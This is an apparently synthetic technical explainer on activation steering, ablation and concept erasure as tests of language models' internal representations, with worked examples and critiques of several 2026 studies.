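# Steering and ablation as tests of a model's internal representations: side effects, robustness and provenance

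## How a model's internal representations are read and changed

A language model converts text into numbers, passes them through many computations and ends with a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Activation steering and ablation change the numbers partway through without changing the parameters the model learned in training. In steering, a researcher adds a pattern to the model's internal state, such as one associated with cheerful text, and observes how the output changes. In ablation, the researcher removes a pattern. Both techniques come from interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. Some people use them to control a model, and others use them to test whether a pattern represents the concept a researcher attributes to it. If it does, changing the pattern should change the behaviour that depends on that concept and leave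 most other behaviour alone.

### Activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token position in the text. An activation can be thought of as a point in a space with one dimension per number. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the number of dimensions as hundreds for small models and up to tens of thousands for large ones.

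Their paper also supplied a picture of the transformer that much later work takes for granted. A running vector, the residual stream, passes through the whole stack at each token position. It begins as the embedding, the vector that the model looks up for the token. Each layer computes something from the current stream and adds the result back in. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes one such step, in simplified form, as

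r' = r + Attention(r) + MLP(r)

where attention moves information between token positions and the MLP (a small feed-forward network) transforms each position on its own.

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so anything in the stream stays there until a later layer adds its negative. A vector that a researcher inserts at a middle layer therefore reaches every later layer by the same route as the model's own intermediate results. Elhage and colleagues point out that the individual numbers in the stream have no special role, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the surrounding matrices to match, and get identical behaviour. This is one reason researchers look for concepts in directions, which combine many of the numbers, rather than in single numbers.

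### Directions, probes and features

A direction is a vector in activation space that a researcher takes to stand for a concept or behaviour. The usual recipe is subtraction. One collects texts that show the concept and texts that lack it, runs the model on both, records the activations at a chosen layer and token position, averages each group and subtracts one average from the other. In the notation of Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, this is

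s = E[h | C = 1] − E[h | C = 0]

where h is the activation, C is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and E means the average. Suppose a model had only two dimensions, and honest answers averaged (5, 1) while dishonest ones averaged (2, 1). The difference is (3, 0). Dividing it by its length gives the unit vector d = (1, 0).

The difference in activations also reflects anything else that varies between the two groups of texts. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, who surveyed more than 130 papers in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), therefore prefer contrastive pairs, such as one question asked twice with opposite instructions, to two sets of unrelated texts. With multiple-choice questions, the answer letters also need shuffling, or the direction may partly represent "A rather than B". When there is no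 natural opposite to subtract, *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) subtracts the average activation over a sample of general training text.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from activations without changing them. A common version multiplies each entry of the activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability that the concept is present. The weights also form a vector, which many researchers use for steering. This vector may not match the difference of averages, because a probe is trained to separate the groups by any means available. Wehner and colleagues also report the criticism that a probe's weights give a direction but not how far to move along it.

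Both recipes require someone to name the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder does not. Its premise is superposition: a model may represent more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which does little harm as long as few concepts are active at once. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few components from a long list. Zhao gives the standard form:

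z = ReLU(Wₑ(a − bₑ) + cₑ)

â = W_d z + b_d

Here a is the original activation, z is the long list of coefficients, â is the reconstruction, and the W, b and c terms are learned. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many coefficients. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W_d is its direction.

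*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of such a dictionary as 16,000 to 65,000 features for a small model and up to 16 million for a large one. The features have no names at first, so people, or more often now another language model, label each one by looking at the texts on which it is most active. The label is a guess about what the feature does, and Wehner and colleagues cite evidence that the contexts in which a feature is active do not always predict the effect of changing it. Training also does not guarantee a feature for any particular concept, so an engineer who wants one for honesty may not find it.

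Difference vectors, linear probes and sparse-autoencoder features all rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, with more of the concept further along it. Researchers have also proposed that models can represent concepts as circles or curved surfaces. If a model represents a concept that way, a single direction will capture at best part of it.

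### Adding a direction and projecting it out

Steering adds a scaled direction to the activation while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

The multiplier α sets the strength of the steering. With h = (3, 4), v = d = (1, 0) and α = 2, the result is h + αv = (5, 4). The remaining layers then process (5, 4) as if the earlier layers had produced it. A negative α shifts h in the direction opposite to v.

Ablation by projection removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

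h' = h − (h·d)d

The dot product h·d measures how far h extends along d. Here it is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, so the formula subtracts (3, 0) and leaves (0, 4). The formula works only if d has length 1. With d = (2, 0), it would subtract too much and give (−9, 4), so for a vector of any other length, the dot product is first divided by d·d. Gaintseva and colleagues also describe a variant that subtracts twice the projection, which turns (3, 4) into its mirror image, (−3, 4). This variant is meant to swap a concept for its absence.

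Steering preserves differences between activations along d, while projection removes them. Take a second activation, (−1, 4). Steering moves the pair to (5, 4) and (1, 4), which are still four units apart, so later layers can distinguish the inputs as well as before. Projection sends both to (0, 4), erasing all the information along d about the two inputs. Steering also has an adjustable strength, which projection lacks. The strength value means little outside a given set-up because vectors differ in length, so Bhalla and colleagues compare methods by the relative change in the activation. The layer, token positions and strength together make up the operating point, which careful experimenters fix before testing.

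Most of this work dates from 2023. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced Activation Addition, which needs only one pair of prompts. For example, it subtracts the activation for "Hate" from the activation for "Love", multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds the result to the model's residual stream. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL (a 1.5-billion-parameter model) raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%. In the same year, Zou and colleagues grouped the reading and control of such vectors under the name representation engineering. Rimsky and colleagues also introduced Contrastive Activation Addition in 2023. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes this method as contrasting average activations over paired prompts with opposite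 answers. Subramani and colleagues had already extracted steering vectors in 2022, but each vector needed a separate optimisation run.

### What to put in place of the thing removed

Ablation always leaves some value behind, and the choice of value affects the result. Projection leaves a zero along one direction, d. Zeroing replaces the entire output of a component, such as one attention head, with zeros. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect the model to treat zero as neutral. If activations on ordinary text average 2 along d, the later layers may seldom have received a 0 there in training, and they may work poorly for that reason alone.

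Replacing the component with its mean over a set of reference texts avoids some of this and, in the example, gives (2, 4). *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that this method deletes the information that varies across the texts and keeps what is constant. What the ablation removes therefore depends on the texts. If they are all in English, it keeps whatever the component contributes to identifying the text as English.

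In transformers, replacing an activation with its mean usually does less damage than setting it to zero. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried to cut a model down to the components that one task needs, and had to keep more of them under zeroing to maintain good performance. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found the reverse in image classifiers, where zeroing did significantly less damage than the mean. A finding that holds under only one replacement value is therefore suspect, which is why *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reran its main zeroing experiments with means.

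Clamping sets a quantity to a value the researcher chooses. For example, clamping the component along d to 10 turns both (3, 4) and (−1, 4) into (10, 4). Researchers often clamp a sparse-autoencoder feature by encoding the activation, overwriting that feature's coefficient and decoding the result. Bhalla and colleagues warn that the same constant can have drastically different effects on different tokens, so they set the coefficient to a multiple of the largest one currently active. Reconstruction is also imperfect, so the decoded activation differs from the original even if nobody edits a feature, and Wehner and colleagues report larger losses of capability as a result. Adding the feature's direction directly to the original activation avoids this reconstruction error.

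Linear concept erasure guarantees that no linear classifier can predict the concept from the activation better than a constant guess would. *LEACE* (2023) proved that this holds exactly when every class has the same average activation. Projecting out a difference of averages therefore already meets the guarantee. In the honesty example, it changes both averages, (5, 1) and (2, 1), to (0, 1). LEACE meets the guarantee with the smallest average squared change to the activations. It rescales them so that they vary equally in all directions, projects there and then undoes the rescaling. Gaintseva and colleagues showed that plain projection changes the activations just as little when they have zero mean and uncorrelated, equal variance in every dimension, but real activations may not meet these conditions. The guarantee also does not cover nonlinear classifiers, and the later layers of a transformer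 are themselves nonlinear, so *LEACE* applies the procedure at every layer in turn when it tests language models.

### Why a probe is not enough

A probe that predicts a concept accurately shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but the model may not use that information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of what activations contain, but they urge caution about drawing conclusions from presence alone. In control tasks, researchers assign meaningless labels to words and train probes to predict them. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) reports that these probes often did well too. They had learned the labels from the identity of the words, so a high score partly reflected the probe's own ability to learn.

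*Amnesic Probing* instead removes the property and measures the effect on the model's main task. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes how this works for syntax. Researchers first check that the model contains syntactic information. They then remove it and test whether next-word prediction worsens by more than it does after they remove an equal amount of random information. Finally, they restore the syntactic information and check whether performance recovers. If removal changes nothing, the model probably wasn't using the information for that task, although a second copy elsewhere in the network would produce the same result. This kind of ablation gives evidence about whether a representation is necessary for a behaviour, while steering gives evidence about whether it is sufficient.

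### Retain sets and off-target drift

A developer might want shorter replies to casual questions. She could average the model's activations over short answers and over long ones, and steer every request with the difference. Casual replies would get shorter, as intended, but a reply about ibuprofen could lose its warning for people with stomach ulcers. This could happen if the long answers in her data contained more caveats than the short ones, because the difference would then capture caution as well as length.

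Her questions about medicines belong in a retain set, which is a set of inputs on which the model's behaviour is meant to stay the same. The lost warning is an example of off-target drift, or a side effect, which is any change the intervention causes on inputs or behaviours it was not meant to affect.

Drift is commonly measured with the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For next-token probabilities P before the intervention and Q after it, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of P × log(P/Q). Suppose that, at the point where the warning would start, the original model gave probability 0.5 to "However" and 0.5 to ending the reply, and the steered model gives 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence there is about 0.51 (with natural logarithms), where 0 would mean no change. Averaged with 999 positions where the probabilities did not change, it falls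 to about 0.0005, so a low average can hide a large change at the point that matters.

The side effects of Activation Addition varied with the model and the measure used. The wedding vector left GPT-2-XL's predictions on unrelated text about as good as before, and Turner and colleagues present the method as one that preserves off-target performance. But when they steered OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, away from toxic language, its toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, while its disfluency score rose from 8.9 to 13.8 and its continuations became less relevant to the prompt. On the newer LLaMA-3, with 8 billion parameters, disfluency rose only from 6.3 to 6.7, but toxicity also fell only slightly, from 0.114 to 0.108.

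## What an intervention can show in principle

When Turner and colleagues added their wedding vector to GPT-2-XL, the model wrote about weddings. This shows that adding the vector at one layer and one strength changed the output on the prompts they tried. It doesn't show that the vector is the model's representation of weddings, since the vector might also stand for churches, parties and formal dress. It also doesn't show that the model uses the vector whenever it writes about weddings, since the model might rely on something else without the intervention. The effect also might not recur on other prompts.

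Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort such claims into three levels, following a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An associational claim is that two things occur together. An interventional claim is that changing one changes the other on average. A counterfactual claim is that, in a particular case, changing one would have changed the other. Evidence for a claim at one level is not enough to support a claim at the next.

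Joshi and colleagues use refusal as their running example. A probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations shows only that the two are associated. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer influences refusal under the tested conditions. The model may still have other routes to refusal, and the effect may disappear on unfamiliar prompts. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could interpret roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence supports. They call these gaps "potential" because a verb such as "encodes" may be a convention of the field rather than a causal claim.

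### Necessity, sufficiency and redundant features

Ablation can show that a representation is necessary for a behavior, and steering can show that it is sufficient. According to Zhao, necessity is shown only for the distribution of inputs tested, and sufficiency only for the context tested. Even if adding a direction makes a model write formally, the addition may bypass the earlier computation that normally produces that direction, so the model may seldom use it without the intervention.

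Joshi and colleagues are stricter about necessity, which they treat as a counterfactual claim about a specific input. Suppose ablating a direction lowers the share of formal replies from 80% to 40%. The average does not show which replies depended on the direction. A researcher can rerun the model on any one prompt, but she still has to specify what she holds fixed and, in particular, whether later layers can change in response to the ablation.

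Ablation can also miss a real cause. For example, a model might write formally whenever a + b is at least 1, where features a and b both equal 1 on formal prompts and 0 on casual ones.

| Prompt | Intervention | a | b | a + b | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | None | 1 | 1 | 2 | Formal |
| Formal | Ablate a | 0 | 1 | 1 | Formal |
| Formal | Ablate b | 1 | 0 | 1 | Formal |
| Formal | Ablate both | 0 | 0 | 0 | Casual |
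| Casual | Add 1 to a | 1 | 0 | 1 | Formal |

Both features cause formality, but ablating either one alone changes nothing because the other still meets the threshold. Steering with a does reveal its influence. If formality instead rose in proportion to a + b, each single ablation would halve it and the researcher would notice.

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study how Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, represents its default assistant character and the personas it plays. They chose steering over ablation because ablating one feature may not remove the information it carries. An autoencoder may split a concept among several features (they assume two or three), and the model can also recover the same information from another token position. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew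 it was tied to, but they give no figures. A researcher can instead ablate groups of features at every position, but this risks damaging more of what she wanted to keep.

Steering is prone to the opposite error, because a large enough push in almost any direction changes something. Danilov and colleagues tested 50 random directions at each of three layers, and between 40% and 72% of them passed the same test as the selected features. To pass, a language-model judge had to find a consistent effect in at least 10 of 12 outputs for at least two groups of prompts. Most of the random effects were hard to characterise, and none brought out the assistant character, whereas some of the selected features did. A consistent effect is therefore weak evidence on its own, and it matters more whether the effect is the one the researcher predicted.

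### A control handle and a causal variable

Suppose steering works as predicted, and politeness rises steadily as the researcher increases the strength. Joshi and colleagues would call this vector a control handle. The claim that the model represents politeness with this vector is stronger, because it requires the vector to correspond to a causal variable, a quantity that the model itself computes and that later layers use to determine how polite the reply will be. A control handle may fail to meet this requirement because it mixes several concepts, because other vectors work equally well, or because it works through a shortcut outside the model's usual computation.

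Other vectors may work equally well. Suppose, for example, that an activation has two coordinates and the later layers set politeness from the first one alone. Adding (1, 0), (1, 5) or (1, −5) then raises politeness by the same amount, so we cannot distinguish these vectors by measuring politeness. If the second coordinate controls the length of the reply, we can distinguish them by measuring length.

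Joshi and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that would help to close the gap:

- **Transfer:** the vector has the same effect on kinds of input that the researcher did not use to build it.
- **Specificity:** the effect is confined to a small subspace.
- **Causal abstraction:** the researcher draws a simple causal diagram of the task, matches its variables to parts of the activations, and checks that changing a part has the consequences the diagram predicts.

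The diagram might, for example, make a greeting depend on politeness and the time of day. Raising politeness should then turn "Hi" into "Good morning" in the morning and "Good evening" at night. If the vector produces "Good morning" at all hours, it controls that phrase rather than politeness.

A developer who only wants politer replies may not care about the difference. Joshi and colleagues discuss a similar view from Nanda and colleagues, who would judge interpretability methods by their success on well-chosen test tasks. They reply that such success predicts success elsewhere only if the tests rule out internal explanations that would work on the test tasks but fail in use. They also accept that steering may require less than editing a single fact, since finding the subspace that holds a concept may be enough without separating the variables inside it. A handle can therefore be enough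 for the developer if she tests it under the conditions in which she will use it.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

The same direction may steer well on one prompt and fail on the next. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain this by splitting the effect of a small step into three factors. They measure the expression of a concept as the total probability the model gives to a list of tokens associated with it. Let p be the next-token probabilities, and let r contain 1 for each token on the list and 0 for every other token. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into changes in the logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities. For a small step v, the change in concept expression is approximately

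Cov(r, Jv) = σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

where the covariance, standard deviations (σ) and correlation run over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability.

Capacity, σ(Jv), measures how much the step changes the tokens' scores relative to one another. A step that raises every score equally has zero capacity and doesn't change the probabilities. Responsiveness, σ(r), measures how easily the concept can become more likely in the given context. If the concept's tokens have total probability q, responsiveness equals √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is 0.5 but about 0.1 when q is 0.01 or 0.99. Alignment, Corr(r, Jv), measures whether the step raises the scores of the concept's tokens or of other tokens, and ranges from −1 to 1.

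Suppose the next word is "green" with probability 0.2, "blue" with 0.5 and "red" with 0.3, and the concept is green. A step that raises only the score of "green", by 2 per unit of strength, has capacity 0.8, responsiveness 0.4 and alignment 1. Their product is 0.32, so a step of strength 0.1 adds about 0.03 to the probability of "green". A step that raises only the score of "blue" at the same rate has the same responsiveness and a higher capacity, 1, but its alignment is −0.5. The product is therefore −0.2, and "green" becomes less likely.

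Shafran and Geva tested the account on 50 concepts in four models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B). Sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions, or roughly 1% of the dimensions of the residual stream. Both these directions and the direction that best promoted a given concept varied with the context. A direction optimal in one context kept at most 40% of its alignment in another.

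They then steered with differences of averages in 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could make steering suppress the concept. Some decline follows mathematically, because the effect of a very small step is the product of these factors. The experiment adds evidence that the same limits apply to actual interventions.

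This helps explain why a direction that a probe reads accurately may steer badly. Shafran and Geva trained probes that could use only the 128 directions with the highest average capacity for each concept and layer. The restriction removed directions that helped predict the concept but had little effect on the output. It improved the median steering score, which combines concept expression with fluency, by 29% overall, and by 17% (Llama) to 118% (Gemma) for individual models. Accuracy at detecting the concept fell from 93.8% to 90.4%.

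The restricted probes improved on ordinary probes, but often did only about as well as a simple difference of averages. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what is wrong with probe directions than for a new steering method. The measure also suits concepts with their own vocabulary, such as geographic locations, better than honesty.

### What projection does to unrelated inputs

Projection subtracts (h·d)d from the activation h at the edited site, so it changes that activation whenever h·d is nonzero. This can happen even when the input is about an unrelated topic.

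In the earlier honesty example, d was (1, 0) and dishonest answers averaged (2, 1). Suppose a request for a soup recipe has the activation (3.5, 7). Projecting out d turns it into (0, 7), a shift of 3.5. The average dishonest answer shifts by only 2, so the recipe request changes more even though it has nothing to do with honesty. Replacing the component along d with its average on ordinary text, m, gives h' = h − (h·d − m)d. If m is 3.5, this leaves the recipe request unchanged but still changes any input whose component along d differs from 3.5.

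If h·d is zero at every layer and token position where she projects, the later layers receive identical numbers and the output cannot change. If it is not zero, the size of the change depends on how sensitive the output is. Shafran and Geva derive an approximation for the KL divergence that a step along any direction causes. Projection is a step of length |h·d| along d, so their result implies

KL ≈ ½ × (h·d)² × (capacity of d)²

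where the capacity is that of the unit vector d in the current context. Doubling the component quadruples the predicted drift. In their experiments with random directions, the predicted divergence closely followed the measured one over a wide range of strengths. A researcher can therefore compute h·d over her retain set before she edits anything and see which inputs are at risk. Steering gives her no such exemption, since it adds the same αv to every activation it reaches, whatever the input is about.

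### Activations the model would not produce itself

Setting an activation to zero may give later layers a value they seldom received in training. Other interventions can also create off-distribution activations, meaning activations unlike those the model normally produces. These can break the model's computation, so ablation can seem to show that the removed activation was necessary when the intervention only caused damage, and steering can seem effective when the change in output is a symptom of that damage.

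Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, checked for this in a network that builds a tour of many points by choosing one stop at a time. They wanted to know whether the network looks ahead. They took its second choice for the next stop, followed the route that would result, and steered the representations of stops further along that route. The network's preference shifted towards its second choice, while steering by the same amount in random directions had no such effect. They then compared the steered representations with the originals.

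| Strength | Norm ratio | Cosine similarity | Relative perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.031 | 0.987 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 1.060 | 0.968 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 1.156 | 0.896 | 0.495 |

The norm ratio is the vector's new length divided by its original length. The cosine similarity is 1 when the new and original vectors point the same way. The relative perturbation is the length of the change divided by the original length. At strength 5, which Askari and colleagues used in their steering experiment, the change was a quarter as long as the original vector. At strength 10, it was half as long, and the vector turned by about 26 degrees. Askari and colleagues set no threshold for an acceptable value, and the table doesn't show where one would lie for a language model.

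These measures give the edited activation's distance from the original, which can differ from its distance to the activations the model normally produces. Suppose that on ordinary text the first coordinate varies widely but the second always stays between 3.9 and 4.1. Moving (3, 4) to (−1, 4) gives a cosine of only 0.63, yet both points are ordinary. Moving it to (3, 4.5) gives a cosine above 0.99, although the model never produces that point on ordinary text. A better check would compare the edited activation with the spread of natural ones in each direction.

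Researchers may deliberately choose an intervention strength that is off-distribution. In their main experiments, Danilov and colleagues added or subtracted twice each feature's peak activation to make the effects easy to see, and they acknowledge that this is off-distribution. Activation patching uses a value the model actually produced, copied from its run on another prompt. Zhao cautions that the copied value may still be incompatible with its new context, so a failed patch does not prove that the activation is irrelevant.

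Declining fluency is another warning sign. When Shafran and Geva kept the text fluent, about 94.5% of the increase in probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. Probability shifted substantially towards other tokens only at higher strengths, as the text became less fluent.

### Degrees of editability

An intervention can succeed in some respects and fail in others, so "editable" is more useful as a matter of degree than as a yes-or-no label. The claim that something is editable gets stronger with each of five conditions it meets, all judged at an operating point fixed beforehand.

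| Condition | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Effect | The intended behaviour changes on new inputs, by more than it does under control directions of the same size |
| Dose response | The behaviour changes steadily over a range of strengths around the operating point |
| Reversal of sign | Subtracting the direction moves the behaviour the opposite way |
| Specificity | Related behaviours and the retain set stay nearly the same |
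| Cost | Any loss of fluency, accuracy or general ability stays within a limit set in advance |

Measuring dose response, or how behavior changes with the strength of an intervention, helps to distinguish control of the behavior from damage to the model, since a model that changes abruptly at one high strength may have stopped working. Researchers can test projection this way too by removing a quarter of the component, then half, then all of it.

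Testing whether subtracting a vector reverses its effect needs more care. If only 2% of completions mention weddings, subtracting the wedding vector can hardly lower that figure, so a researcher should test the reversal on prompts where weddings are common. Sparse-autoencoder features pose a further problem because their activations are never negative. Subtracting a feature's direction beyond zero activation creates a state that does not occur naturally, and the result need not be the opposite of the feature's effect. Danilov and colleagues found features that made text more vivid and literary when added and brought out the assistant character when subtracted. Because they used a single magnitude in each direction, how these effects vary with steering strength remains unknown.

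## Experiments on whether a readable representation can be edited

To test whether a representation can be edited, researchers usually first show that a signal is present, using a probe or a difference of averages, and then steer or ablate along the resulting direction and measure behaviour. In several studies from 2026, researchers found the signal but the edit failed. This could mean that the representation is not editable, because the model doesn't use it or uses it for too much else. It could also mean that the researchers picked the wrong method, layer or strength.

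### Overthinking in medical questions

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) tried to correct one kind of mistake that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. The model answered each of 10,178 training questions ten times, reasoning step by step. If at least six of the ten answers to a question were right, Liu labelled any wrong answer to it longer than 200 tokens as "overthinking". This label covered 10,713 of the 34,532 wrong answers, or 31%.

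Over 99% of wrong answers were longer than 200 tokens, so the length condition excludes almost none of them. In practice, despite what its name suggests, the label means only a wrong answer to a question the model usually gets right.

Liu trained a probe on activations at the last token of each answer. It separated overthinking from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing "other". In the abstract, Liu reports the 71.6% as balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two classes and is 50% for guessing. But the body gives a balanced accuracy of 62.3%, because the probe correctly classified only 34% of overthinking answers and 90% of the others. The probe therefore detects a real but weak signal. A separate probe that distinguished overthinking from correct answers reached 81.5%.

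Liu then steered the model on 1,273 test questions, using 29 configurations from five families. Contrastive steering added the average activation on correct answers minus the average on wrong ones. Probe-guided steering used a probe's weights, and multi-layer steering added vectors at three or five layers at once. Prompt-end steering took its vectors from the last token before the answer began. Subspace steering limited the correction to between one and five directions. At a strength of 1.5, the added vector was about 17% as long as the activation.

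| Family | Configurations | Change in accuracy (points) | Significant losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3 | −12.1 to +0.2 | 1 |
| Probe-guided | 9 | −3.8 to +1.5 | 2 |
| Multi-layer | 2 | −1.6 to +0.2 | 0 |
| Prompt-end | 4 | +0.2 to +1.6 | 0 |
| Subspace | 11 | −6.2 to +1.8 | 4 |

No configuration improved accuracy significantly, and seven reduced it significantly (before any correction for the number of tests). The other 22 changed it by −2.6 to +1.8 points. Nine more configurations on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed accuracy by less than a point.

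The shared direction is the average of the vectors for overthinking and two other types of mistake, and it points from wrong answers towards correct ones. Yet adding it on every question cut accuracy by 12.1 points, from 65.1% to 53.0%. On average, about 88% of the squared length of each type's vector lay along this direction, so little of the overthinking vector was specific to overthinking.

Steering also had large effects that don't show in the average accuracy. In three conditions that Liu examined more closely, between 38% and 56% of answers changed, and one answer letter came to account for 33% to 52% of them. Correcting a medical answer is harder than making a reply formal, because the same vector would have to turn B into D on one question and A into C on the next. It could only help by improving whatever computation finds the answer.

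Liu also projected the overthinking direction out of the activations at layer 16. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points, as 177 answers went from right to wrong and 131 from wrong to right. Projecting out ten random directions, one at a time, changed accuracy by +0.3 points on average, with a range of −2.0 to +3.3. Liu tested the random directions on only 300 questions. On those questions, projecting out the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.9 points.

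Removing the overthinking direction thus did more damage than removing any of the random ones, but the comparison is uneven. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given activation, so projecting it out typically removes a component about 1/64 as long as the activation. Projecting out a difference of averages may remove much more. The abstract attributes the loss to LEACE, but Liu used plain projection. With a variant that partly rescaled the activations, the loss was 2.1 points, which was not significant. Liu suggests that overthinking may share a direction with computations the model needs for medical questions, or that the direction may itself be part of correct reasoning. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

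To check that the steering code worked, Liu used it on refusal, which other researchers had already steered. The model refused 4 of 50 borderline requests without steering and up to 9 when steered towards refusal. Steering away from refusal made almost no difference, though with only 4 refusals to begin with, the number could not fall much. The refusal rate differed between the two steering directions on seven requests, and on all seven it was higher when the model was steered towards refusal (one-sided p = 0.008).

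This rules out broken code but doesn't show that the settings suited the medical task, because the refusal control used layers 26 to 28 and strengths of 2 to 6, while most of the medical steering used layer 16 and strengths of at most 3. Liu also steered truthfulness on 417 multiple-choice questions, a task closer to MedQA, and found no significant gain either.

### Weak points in the medical evidence

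Removing three contrastive directions from the activations cut the accuracy of a classifier for three types of mistake from 51.4% to 25.8%, while removing random directions had no effect. The result was suspicious because 25.8% is below the 33.3% expected from guessing. When Liu computed the directions on one part of the data and tested them on another, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. The first result had come from overfitting, and the classifier did not depend on those directions.

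The steering results are also less precise than the number of configurations suggests. For one typical configuration, the change was −0.2 points with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to +2.4, so a gain of two points remains possible. Liu argues that the 29 results together make a true gain of 2.5 points or more extremely unlikely. The calculation overstates how unlikely such a gain is if it treats the configurations as independent, because they share the same test questions and many of the same underlying vectors. The unsteered model's accuracy also varied from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs.

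Another difficulty is that the probe used the last token of a finished answer, whereas steering acted while the model was still writing. A probe at the end of the prompt had a balanced accuracy of only 54.4%, which suggests that most of the signal forms during the answer. A vector averaged over finished answers may therefore not work well for steering an answer in progress.

The same kind of signal was still useful for monitoring. Liu withheld the 40% of test answers that a correctness probe rated least reliable, and accuracy on the remaining answers rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%.

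### Steering at different stages of training

The gap between reading and editing might close as a model grows or trains for longer. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested this on Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints (copies saved throughout training). The study covered six model sizes (160 million to 12 billion parameters), eight checkpoints per size and four types of simple task. Xun fixed the hypotheses, thresholds and decision rules before collecting the main data.

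The probes were almost perfect from the first checkpoint, after 1,000 training steps. Their AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, was at least 0.990 everywhere. Xun then added the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and measured how far the correct token's logit exceeded that of the closest competing token. Xun compared this with the effect of adding random directions of the same length at the same site.

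In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and checkpoint, the effect was within two standard deviations of the average random effect. Four of the other five effects were harmful, all in the first 2,000 steps. The only significant benefit was in the largest model at step 8,000, and it was gone by step 16,000. By chance, about two of the 48 effects would fall outside two standard deviations.

Steering's failure early in training is unsurprising, because the models could barely do the tasks. At step 1,000, the 12-billion-parameter model's own output separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.524, close to chance. The last checkpoint is more informative, because the model's AUROC had risen to 0.909 and steering still had no detectable effect. At none of the six sizes had the probe's direction gained a detectable influence by the end of training, although the paper's subtitle describes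 representations that become readable "before they become causal".

The edits may have been too small to test the question. The largest average effect in the study was 0.016 logits. In the two largest models, a typical random direction had an effect of about 0.03, so an effect of 0.016 would have been indistinguishable from noise. Xun replies that the effect stayed flat across all the strengths tested and that the random directions had the same length. But if the edits were too small, neither the probe's direction nor the random ones would have an effect, whether or not the model uses the probe's direction. Adding a direction already known to change these answers, at the same length, would have shown whether the edits were large enough.

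Xun's explanation is that later layers use the signal less and less. In the largest model, the typical component along the probe's direction grew 57-fold during training, while the steering effect at the end was only about 0.1% of that component's size. The ratio is weaker evidence than the growth, because it falls whenever the component grows and the effect stays the same. A replication on two sizes of another model family, OLMo-2, found a smaller version of the same pattern, and Xun graded the replication "weak" under preset rules.

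### Paper losses and settled losses

People tend to take more risk after a loss that exists only on paper and less once the loss is settled. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, asked whether Gemma 3 4B represents this distinction and uses it when betting. They computed a direction at layer 18 by subtracting the average activation on open ("paper") prompts from the average on settled ones, using 756 matched pairs. The settled prompt lay further along this direction in 91.1% of 756 new pairs and in 92.9% of 28 pairs written by a different model.

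They then steered the model at strengths from −50 to +150 on 648 prompts that asked for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk rating from 1 to 5. The median change in both answers was zero at every strength. The mean wager rose by 7 to 15 francs at positive strengths, but it also rose by 12 francs at −50. If steering controlled the wager, positive and negative strengths should have moved it in opposite directions.

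Walsh and Barkett found that reversing the sign of the steering did not reverse the measured changes. They take this as evidence that the steering was not simply too weak, because even weak steering should have the opposite effect when its sign is reversed. This follows only if the effect is larger than the noise. They report neither confidence intervals for the changes nor a comparison with random directions, so they could have missed a small effect that did reverse.

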